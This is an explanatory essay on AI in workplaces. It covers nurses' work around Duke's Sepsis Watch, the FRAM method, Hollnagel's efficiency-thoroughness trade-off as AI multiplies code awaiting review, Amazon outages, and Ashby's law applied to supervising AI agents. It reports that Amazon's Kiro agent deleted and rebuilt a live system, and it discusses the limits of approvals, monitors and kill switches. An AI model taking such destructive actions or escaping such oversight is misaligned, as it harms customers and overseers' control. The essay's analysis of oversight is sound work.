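The best-documented case is Sepsis Watch, an early-warning tool at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the development team, reports that about one in five patients admitted there develop sepsis, and about one in ten of those die during their stay. Since 2015, American hospitals have had to report how well they comply with a standard sepsis treatment. Duke's results had been comparatively poor, and in 2016 a group of its physicians proposed the project.

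The tool used deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large numbers of examples. When a patient entered the emergency department, the model read the electronic record and estimated the risk of sepsis. High-risk patients appeared as cards on an iPad, which a nurse checked regularly. The nurse phoned the physician responsible for the patient to report the risk category. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment, the nurse tracked the treatment on the iPad until it was complete.

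The phone call takes up one sentence in this outline, but it turned out to be the difficult part. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article, reports that some doctors responded to the warnings with indifference or suspicion and asked why the software had picked out a particular patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses.

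The developers had anticipated part of this problem. They put less priority on explaining the model's output and tried to earn trust through documentation and tests on Duke's own patients. They argued that doctors already rely on laboratory results without knowing exactly how the tests work. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a doctor orders a blood test to answer a question she already has. She had not asked for a Sepsis Watch call, which might concern a patient she thought was doing fine, and the nurse who called had to deal with her doubts.

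The tool also reversed the usual direction of advice. PS News (2023) reports that it upset the established power relations between doctors and nurses. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 study of the project, uses the term "repair work" for what people did to fit the tool into the hospital. The rapid response nurses did most of this work. They worked around the professional hierarchy, managed their own and the doctors' feelings, and thought carefully about how to present a risk score. They also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and repair*, a talk with Sarro and the project's program manager.

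An essay that McNealy (2020) quoted in *Sepsis Watch in Practice* rejects the idea that "repair" means putting things back as they were. The nurses were creating a routine that had not been part of the hospital's earlier practice or the design.

The model's score appeared on a nurse's iPad, so it affected treatment only if a doctor listened to the nurse. Without the nurses' work, the model could have been just as accurate and changed very little. WIRED gave the nurses much of the credit for the tool's continued use at Duke.

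It is harder to say how many patients would have lost out without the repair work, because no second emergency department used the same model without it. The evidence comes from fieldwork, including 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation, which Elish began while the team was still developing the tool (Elish, 2018). It can establish what the nurses did and why they thought it necessary. Elish had independent funding, but she also co-wrote the developers' paper, so the two accounts aren't fully separate. The 2020 report, as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, makes the broader claim that disruptive innovation "will always require corresponding repair work." A study of one hospital can't show that such work is always required, but it gives other hospitals a good reason to budget for it.

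Risk assessors can easily leave such work out. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed methods for evaluating the risk of AI systems and found none whose risk formula included the fit between the software, its operators and the organization. Their example is an AI system, designed only on paper, for a port where ships take on liquid hydrogen. It would predict whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators could act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Under the usual formula, the calculated risk falls when engineers add monitors that check the AI, whether or not anyone has trained the operators.

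The paper proposes an extra factor for this fit, which ranges from just above 0 to 2, with values above 1 increasing the risk. This at least includes the operators in the calculation. But if an assessor simply multiplies the risk by this factor, even the worst organization only doubles it, which seems far too low if nobody in the control room believes the warning. The assessor also has to estimate the factor, and could base the estimate on training records and a safety manual, which describe work-as-imagined.

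### Drawing the gap with FRAM

Analysts can use Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for such gaps before anyone gets hurt. The analyst breaks an activity into functions, which are things that somebody or something does, and describes up to six aspects of each. The input starts the function or is what the function acts on, and the output is its result. A precondition must hold before the function can begin. Resources are the people and materials it needs, control is whatever guides or monitors it, and time covers deadlines and delays. The analyst then connects the functions, since the output of one may be an input, precondition or resource for another.

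Here is the nurse's call from Sepsis Watch in that form. An asterisk marks anything that the developers' short outline omits but the later accounts of the nurses' work suggest.

```
 TIME                            CONTROL
 a moment when the               instruction to report the risk;
 physician can talk *            doctor-nurse hierarchy *
              \                     /
               \                   /
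 INPUT          +-----------------+          OUTPUT
 high-risk ---> |   NURSE CALLS   | --->     a warning the
 card on iPad   |    PHYSICIAN    |          physician takes
                +-----------------+          seriously *
               /                   \
              /                     \
 PRECONDITION                    RESOURCES
 physician willing to            nurse, iPad, phone;
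 hear advice from a nurse *      knowledge of schedules *
```

The asterisked items let an analyst ask where each one comes from. Without them, the diagram shows only a card going in and a phone call coming out. No function in the outline produces a willing physician or determines when to ring, so the nurse has to secure the physician's cooperation and choose the moment. The diagram also shows how ordinary variations can combine. A busy doctor, a nurse new to the team and a score without an explanation are each manageable, but together they may leave a sick patient waiting, even though the model was right and the nurse made the call.

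Clay-Williams and colleagues applied FRAM to two draft guidelines and found the missing message to the surgeons in one of them. The other draft came from Denmark, where an intensive care unit and a medical ward were quarreling over transfers. Clinicians from both sides spent an hour and a half building a model with nine functions. None of the functions served the guideline's main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure. Several depended on a short-notice meeting between a doctor and a nurse from each department. Once the clinicians saw this, they decided the meeting was unrealistic.

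Both units rewrote their guidelines. The paper gives no figures on how patients fared afterwards, and its authors say that the discussions mattered most, with FRAM as an aid. The models also may not show the work as done, because one researcher built the first Australian model from the written plan and the Danish clinicians built theirs in discussion around a table. The method therefore exposed contradictions in the work as prescribed and as disclosed. It usefully did so with few resources and before any harm, but a practice that everyone at the table considered taboo could have stayed hidden.

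Two years later, Hollnagel warned against simply rewriting work as imagined to match work as done, because working conditions keep changing. A team that models an AI tool once, before launch, will have an accurate picture of the work only for a while.

### Could AI learn the work as people do it?

These problems may prove temporary if developers can train systems on traces of real activity, such as messages, phone records and the times at which staff open drug cabinets, instead of relying on manuals. Such data could show that a ward routinely gives its ten o'clock doses at twenty to eleven, which whoever wrote the procedure may not have known. Software can also compare thousands of shifts, far more than any ergonomist could watch.

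The records still have systematic gaps. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory treats "work-as-documented" and "work-as-observed" as separate perspectives, each with its own limitations. A phone log from Duke would show when a nurse called and for how long, but not that she had waited ten minutes because the doctor was with a dying patient, or that she had considered going to find him in person. Problems that someone resolved early may not be recorded at all. People also leave out what they take for granted and what might get them into trouble, and they have more reason to be careful if they know that a company is recording them to train its software.

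Better recording would fill some of these gaps, but it wouldn't show developers which habits are worth copying. A system that learns from what nurses do will learn both the postponed breathing test and the skipped drug check. Unsafe shortcuts can become normal practice, and then they will be among the most common patterns in the data.

Records of past work also can't show the work that a new tool will create. Before Sepsis Watch, no nurse at Duke had needed to phone a doctor about that model's score, so records couldn't have shown the developers how to make those calls. They could only learn this by putting the tool into use and watching. Shorrock recommends designing procedures in general this way, by introducing a prototype in small steps, testing it against the real work, revising it, and continuing to monitor the gap between work as imagined and work as done. For a hospital, that means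 trying the tool on one ward, including its night shifts, before the other wards get it, and paying the nurses for the time they spend making it work.

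## The trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness when AI speeds up work

The *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off* is the choice between doing work quickly and doing it carefully when time and resources are limited. In his 2009 book on the trade-off, *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel argues that people and organizations nearly always have to divide their time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out. They can't maximize both, and an activity that gets too little of either is likely to fail.

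In slides on this trade-off, Hollnagel (2013) gives an example from the controllers who guide planes toward Frankfurt. One instruction takes about 4.7 seconds in the standard wording, and controllers cut it to about 3.0 by dropping words such as "cleared" and "approved". With fifty arrivals an hour, they make more than 700 transmissions. If each took 4.7 seconds, they would be talking for 55 minutes of every hour, not counting the time pilots take to read instructions back. The shortcut breaks the rules, but the airport could hardly handle that many arrivals without it.

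The slides also include a 1931 report about a saw operator who lost his thumb. Over three months, he had pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick more than 1,500 times without being hurt. Hollnagel says that such a trade-off is never wrong in itself, and that managers demand thoroughness only after an accident shows it was needed.

The principle is close to a truism when stated this generally, since anyone with limited time has to divide it. Hollnagel makes the principle more useful by listing the particular shortcuts people take.

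### When everyone relies on someone else's check

Hollnagel phrases the shortcuts as things people tell themselves at work, such as "It looks fine", "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" and "We must get this done". In *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, Hounsgaard (2018) describes how she uses seventeen of these rules to find weak points in Danish health care. Two of them are dangerous together: "It will be checked later by someone else" and "It has been checked earlier by someone else". Each is reasonable if the other person does check, but if each person relies on the other, nobody checks.

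Hounsgaard found something close to this in the handling of CT scans. A family doctor read only the headings of the hospital's scan reports, to save time for other patients, and assumed the headings covered every finding that needed action. The hospital's procedure required staff to put only the main finding, about the suspected cancer, in the heading. Physicians at the spine center that received the referral normally looked at the referral letter and the patient's age but not the scan. They had to assess every referral the same day, and they believed the hospital and the family doctor had already checked the scan. An unexpected finding further down the report could therefore get past all of them.

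Partial reliance also does harm. Suppose two nurses each miss 10 percent of wrong doses when they check carefully and independently. Together they miss 1 percent. If each only glances at the dose because the other will look too, and so misses 40 percent, together they miss 16 percent, which is more than one careful nurse would miss alone. Human Reliability (2024) describes a hospital version in which one nurse held up a bag of clear fluid and a colleague confirmed from across the room that it was saline. Nurses called this the "goldfish check" because, from that distance, the colleague could really only confirm that the bag had no goldfish in it.

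### Where the saved time goes

Woods's *law of stretched systems* predicts that faster tools usually won't ease the trade-off, because organizations soon use any gain in capacity for more output or a faster pace instead of giving people more time to be careful. For example, a hospital that buys a scanner that works twice as fast will probably book twice as many patients, leaving its radiologists half as long for each. In *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods teaches the law and warns that the adaptations a system depends on can make it brittle later if nobody manages them.

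Managers can choose to keep some slack, so "law" is a strong word for this. But they often make plans that depend on the gain before they have it. Hollnagel's slides list the targets of a European air traffic program that was supposed to triple capacity, make flying ten times safer and halve costs at the same time.

AI coding tools put this pressure on whoever reviews the code. Suppose a programmer spends her whole 480-minute day reviewing her colleagues' changes, and they send her 10 a day. She has 48 minutes for each. If AI multiplies their output by 2.09, she gets about 21 changes and has 23 minutes for each. If the typical change also grows from 35 lines to 61, her time per line falls from 82 seconds to 23. To keep giving each change 48 minutes, she would have to leave more than half of them unread. Her colleagues could use the time AI saves them to help review, but under the law of stretched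 systems they will spend it producing more changes.

### A company that doubled its output

The growth figures in that example come from a mid-sized software firm studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity within a year, and he chose to measure this by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the shared version.

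The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46, and some of their stricter methods give a smaller effect. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company paid for as much of it as they wanted, so other firms might gain less.

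Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 percent. Combining the human shares with the growth in volume gives these approximate counts:

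| What human reviewers did | Before, per 100 pull requests | By April 2026, in the same length of time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Did not review | 11 | 100 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes grew faster. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, which the records can't show. Reviewers also don't seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. Pull requests labeled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments than similar ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging.

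Other studies also find that review has become less thorough, though not all do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People there kept reviewing about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower. By June 2026, however, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted work and 46 percent for the rest. Wordier code could explain some of that fall, because it spreads the same number of comments over more lines. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull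 requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, even though they merged faster.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if less human review had let more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent, and it is weak evidence of quality when reviewing has become more lenient.

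The flat revert rate is evidence against the simple prediction that quality drops soon after human review decreases. Many of the lost reviews may have found few problems, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The result is compatible with Hollnagel's principle, since he expects most trade-offs to succeed, but that also makes the principle much more useful for predicting how people will spend their time than for predicting the results.

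A revert rate doesn't capture every failure, though. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it, so a security hole that nobody has found doesn't count. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Because the rate is a share, it can also stay flat while the number of failures grows, and reverts per developer did rise 1.4-fold.

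Rare disasters would hardly affect the share of changes that developers revert. If one change in 10,000 causes a serious outage and that risk doubles, the share rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. The share also cannot show whether code is getting harder to maintain each year, reviewing standards are gradually slipping, or reviewers are losing their skill.

### More code, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group had less access to AI. With all the tools together, *commits* (saved bundles of changes to the code) rose by 180 percent, but the number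 of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent and software releases by only 30 percent.

The contrast between 180 and 30 is a little unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate how agents that work unattended affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

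Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work further along, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for code and human effort, shows how tight the limit is. Both inputs start at 1:

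```
output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)
```

If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output to no more than 1.26.

Economists call the human stage a bottleneck, but a safety engineer might call part of it a barrier. If releases lag because people are still testing and rejecting bad changes, some thoroughness has survived the increase in code. The study measures quality only indirectly, so it can't show how much. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but their total use in the first three months did not, so some of the extra software may have been unwanted. A manager who sees only the lag will be tempted to shorten it by cutting approvals without knowing which ones were useful.

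### Amazon's outages

Outages at Amazon have become the standard example of AI-assisted changes being made faster than they can be checked. The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, and Amazon disputes much of it.

The first case was at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change it, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent deleted the system's environment and rebuilt it. The Stack reported that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

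Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also denies that the second outage happened, but it did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

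The two sides disagree less about what happened in December than they seem to. An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and changes could go live without a second person reviewing them. That was a failure of thoroughness whether or not anyone blames AI. Neither account indicates that reviewers were overloaded, so the case doesn't show that AI's speed caused this failure.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a briefing note for a meeting about the problems mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. Fortune adds that someone later deleted a reference to such changes from the document.

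Amazon denies introducing the new sign-off rule reported in Ars Technica's headline. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In the incident involving the tool, Amazon says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is right, the incident is a good example of "It has been checked earlier by someone else", because the engineer relied on an answer drawn from a wiki that nobody had kept up to date.

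The much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which Woods cites in his slides, doesn't belong on this list. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, and automation software isn't necessarily AI.

### Buying thoroughness with AI

Defenders of AI coding tools can reply that AI also makes checking easier. An automated reviewer can read every line at any hour, and an agent can write tests that programmers wouldn't have had time to write. Hollnagel wrote in 2009 (quoted in mamund, 2014) that machines don't make the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off unless someone designs it into them. Developers now design it into many AI models by letting customers set how much effort a model puts into a task. A company could pay for more effort on its riskiest changes.

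He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, so there is little evidence yet on how good these checks are. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot were about 21 percent less likely to merge at any given moment than pull requests Copilot hadn't reviewed. The reviewer may have exposed bad code, or the project's maintainers may distrust bots. Automated review also takes up people's time. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all the comments, and people had to read them or decide to skip them.

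A second check adds the most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose a model writing code reads a customer's date, 03/04, as March 4 when the customer meant April 3. If the same model writes the test, it will probably misread the date again, and the wrong code will pass. A different model may still make the same mistake if it works from the same ambiguous instructions. In the Amazon case, a second AI tool that consulted the same outdated wiki would have been little help.

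A check is better when the expected answer comes from an independent source. Programmers can run the old and new versions of a billing system on last month's real orders and compare the totals. Someone who has talked to the customer can write the tests before the agent starts, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. A company can also measure how independent its automated reviewer is from its human reviewers by planting known faults in some test changes. If the automated reviewer misses 10 percent of all faults but 60 percent of those that human reviewers miss, the two are far from independent.

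Even a good automated check is less valuable if it makes people less careful. A reviewer who sees that the software has approved a change has good reason to think it looks fine. Companies may also use the gain to work faster, as the law of stretched systems predicts. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the company began approving some changes automatically after AI review, with no human review.

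Hollnagel did not want everyone to be thorough all the time, because that would bring most work to a halt. In another passage that mamund quotes, he suggests insisting on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another and a mistake would have serious consequences. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output. The reviewer with 21 changes a day could give an hour each to the five most dangerous and about 11 minutes to each of the others. She would have to pick those five before reading them, and size is a poor guide, because a one-line change to someone's access permissions can do more damage than 600 lines of new page layout.

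## Ashby's law: how much variety a controller of AI needs

A code reviewer who can only accept or refuse a change has little influence over what it contains, however carefully she reads it. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* quantifies this kind of limit. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), he derives the law from a game between a source of disturbances and a controller who tries to keep the outcome steady.

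*Variety* is the number of states an observer can tell apart. A traffic light that shows red, amber or green has a variety of three. People often express variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so 8 states are 3 bits and 3 states are about 1.6 bits. The count depends on what the observer cares about. An electrician who also distinguishes bright bulbs from dim ones would count more states in the same light. *Requisite variety* is the number of distinct responses a controller needs to hold an outcome steady against a given variety of disturbances.

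### Eight disturbances, four responses

In Ashby's game, the disturbance determines the row of a table. The controller observes the row and selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The controller below has four possible responses and faces eight possible disturbances. Its goal is to produce the same outcome every time.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
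|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | H | G | F |
| 2 | B | **A** | H | G |
| 3 | C | B | **A** | H |
| 4 | D | C | B | **A** |
| 5 | **E** | D | C | B |
| 6 | F | **E** | D | C |
| 7 | G | F | **E** | D |
| 8 | H | G | F | **E** |

Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A controller who always gives the same response therefore gets eight different outcomes. A controller who changes columns can get A for the first four disturbances. This uses the only A in every column, so the best remaining plan is to accept E for the other four.

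In any table of this kind, each outcome appears at most once per column, so with four columns it can cover at most four disturbances. Eight disturbances therefore leave at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction, and the minimum variety of outcomes is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Two outcomes is the minimum, and some tables would leave more. The remaining outcomes may also be bad. If A is the right dose of a drug and E is ten times that dose, the controller has reduced the variety as far as possible and still poisons some patients. Ashby therefore judges a controller by whether the outcomes stay within an acceptable set.

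The result depends heavily on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. If each outcome instead appears twice in every column, four responses may be enough to hold the outcome constant across all eight disturbances. In general, if each outcome appears *k* times per column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. An off switch is the extreme case, because it gives the same outcome whatever the disturbance, so a single response is enough.

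Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it only describes how anyone can arrange a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. The arithmetic is certain, but it takes evidence to show whether a given hospital or company fits the table. Ashby himself applied the law to politics rather hastily when he said that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". That figure depends on whether one counts what millions of subordinates did on his orders.

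### The limit in bits

Ashby also proved a version of the law for disturbances that keep coming and aren't equally likely. It uses *entropy*, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. When all states are equally likely, entropy is the logarithm of their number. Otherwise it is lower.

```
H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)
```

This version assumes that, for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, which corresponds to the rule about columns. Learning the response can remove at most H(response) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, so at least H(disturbance) − H(response) remains. By the assumption, at least that much uncertainty also remains about the outcome. Someone who doesn't know the response can't be less uncertain, so H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response). A controller can reach this minimum only if the disturbance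 fully determines the response, because randomness in the response adds to H(response) without countering the disturbance.

The controller also has to find out what the disturbance is. Ashby says that a controller's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to take in and pass on information. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and set the rudder to one of fifty positions every second. Together, these commands can carry about 6.3 bits per second. In fog, the captain can still send the same commands, but he can't use them to avoid a rock he can't see.

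Entropy is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose the first disturbance in the table occurs 93 percent of the time and the other seven occur 1 percent of the time each. The entropy of the disturbances falls from 3 bits to about 0.56. Four responses can provide up to 2 bits, which is more than that, but the last four disturbances, which together occur 4 percent of the time, still lead to E. If E is a fatal dose, the number of disturbances is more informative than their entropy, which is an average.

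### The tortoise and the fencer

A controller with too little variety can either reduce the variety of disturbances that reach it or increase the variety of its responses. Ashby's example of the first is a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of bites and blows harmless without the tortoise having to tell them apart. His example of the second is a fencer, who wears no armor and so has to watch his opponent closely and meet each attack with the right parry.

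For an AI agent, a shell is a restriction on what it can do. A company might let its agent read customers' accounts but not change them. This prevents many harmful changes that nobody has thought of, but it also prevents all the useful ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

The fencer needs training and attention to maintain his responses, and each extra one is another he can use at the wrong moment. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), about agents in a factory-building computer game, describes response variety as something that takes resources to maintain and is worth reducing when it isn't needed. An assembly line makes one product faster than a human worker can, but the worker can make many products. The paper describes a hierarchy in which each level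 handles the variety it is responsible for and passes the rest up. A pharmacy could use this arrangement for repeat prescriptions, with software filling the routine ones and a pharmacist handling the unusual ones. This would depend on the software recognizing which prescriptions are unusual.

### A supervisor who can approve, reject or ask

Companies often require a person to approve an AI agent's decisions before it acts on them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends this for high-consequence infrastructure work, such as restoring a service.

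Suppose a power company's AI agent proposes one of 1,024 possible plans for restoring electricity after a storm. Its supervisor can approve the plan, reject it or ask a question about it. The choice of plan carries up to 10 bits of information, and her reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Rejecting any of the 1,024 plans has the same immediate effect: the agent doesn't carry it out. The column rule therefore fails here, so subtracting the supervisor's variety from the agent's doesn't show that 8.4 bits of the agent's behavior are beyond her control. If she can recognize the dangerous plans, she can block all of them just by approving or rejecting each plan.

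She has much less control if she wants the best plan and not just a safe one. If only one of the 1,024 plans is right for tonight and the agent proposes them in random order, she will reject about 500 on average before it comes up. Asking a question tells her more about a plan but doesn't change it. Over seven rounds, her replies can form 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences, more than the number of plans, but this helps only if the agent uses each reply to narrow its search. She would do better if she could tell the agent to reconnect the hospital first.

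The 1.6 bits is also a maximum, which she reaches only if she uses the three replies equally often. If she approves 98 percent of plans, rejects 1 percent and questions 1 percent, her replies carry about 0.16 bits each. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, call what a system can do its *intrinsic variety* and what it will actually do its *effective variety*. Low effective variety doesn't prove that the supervisor is careless, since most of the plans may be good, but if she would approve any plan, the outcomes would be the same without her.

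Hiring a second supervisor with the same three options adds useful variety only if the pair's combined replies can make the agent do more different things. Two people can give nine combinations of replies, or 3.2 bits. Suppose any rejection blocks the plan and, if nobody rejects it, any question delays it. Then five of the nine combinations block the plan, three delay it and one lets it through. Under the same rule, ten supervisors can give 59,049 combinations, but these still lead to only those three outcomes.

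Extra supervisors may spot more of the dangerous plans, provided they don't all rely on one another's checks. The company could also relieve any overload by dividing the plans among them. Neither arrangement gives anyone a new way to respond. To add variety, the company has to give the supervisors different powers. One might be able to change the order in which neighborhoods get their electricity back, and another to send out a repair crew.

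### Does a good controller need a model?

AI researchers often cite Ashby's law together with a later theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Conant and Ashby claimed to show that regulating a system requires building a model of it, but they proved something narrower.

Conant and Ashby assume that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities, and that each state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, as low as possible. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by using one of those responses more often and the other less, so it wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must therefore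 lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because a fixed rule determines its actions from the system's states. By that standard, a card on a ward wall that lists one response for each alarm could be a model of the ward, although nobody could use it to predict anything. A regulator that always gives the same response could also qualify, if that response was the best one in every state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, and call these "unnecessarily complex".

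In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the original good regulator paper had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a math paper. People usually take a model to be something that reconstructs the system's variables internally, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator does this. Wentworth offers a different theorem, in which a regulator must build an internal model under certain conditions because it can receive only limited information. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also mentions criticism of the original paper's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

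Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that many artificial agents perform tasks with no apparent model, but prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Those beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer could attribute different ones, so a company can't use this result to find out whether its supervisors understand an agent.

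In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby also make a distinction that is more useful for supervising AI, between regulators that respond to errors and those that respond to the causes of errors. A cow can generate heat after its blood has cooled, but normally its skin senses cold air and its body reacts before its blood temperature drops. A regulator that waits for an error can never be perfect, because the error has to happen first. A hospital that reviews its prescribing software only after a patient comes to harm has the same problem.

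### How writers on AI governance use the law

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, cites both results in discussing the limits of human oversight. It also cites the view that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, so machines should absorb the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

Ashby's work gives this division of labor some support. He adds to his game a person who chooses the target and leaves a regulator to achieve it. If the regulator is perfect, that person has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. Someone who chooses among three targets then needs only 1.6 bits. An imperfect regulator lets some of the disturbances through, and the person above it has to handle or tolerate them. So people can in principle control a great deal by setting boundaries, but in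 practice their control depends on how good the machines are, which no theorem can establish.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a company shouldn't rely only on occasional audits to oversee a fleet of agents, because an audit happens once while the agents keep generating new behavior. He calls this an application of Ashby's law, not a proof. The argument is sound if auditors can only write a report. But if they can take away an agent's access to the payment system, one audit limits what the agent does every day afterwards.

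Janssen also gives an example in which a lack of information limits control. One agent in a bank may read confidential documents about a deal, and another may send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but passing information from the documents to the traders is a violation. An ordinary log records that one agent read and the other sent, but not whether the message drew on the documents. A supervisor relying on that log wouldn't know which response to use, however many were available.

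*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) misstates Ashby's law by claiming that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralize all disturbances. A circuit breaker has only two states, yet it protects the wiring from thousands of combinations of appliances that could overload the circuit, because cutting the current ends every overload. The claim omits Ashby's condition that different disturbances must lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same.

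Chin and colleagues also stretch the law when they say that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety. A weak heater with a hundred settings has more variety than a strong one with two, but it still leaves the room cold, because strength is a separate requirement. In their better example, a shepherd with a dog can control where the flock goes without controlling each sheep, so the variety needed depends on whether the goal concerns the flock or the individual animals.

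Shutting down an agent is similar. If the only goal is to stop it from sending emails, one switch blocks every email it might send. But the switch has to work in time, and stopping has to be safe. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work well for agents, some of which take irreversible actions. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could also leave both the old and the new copies incomplete.

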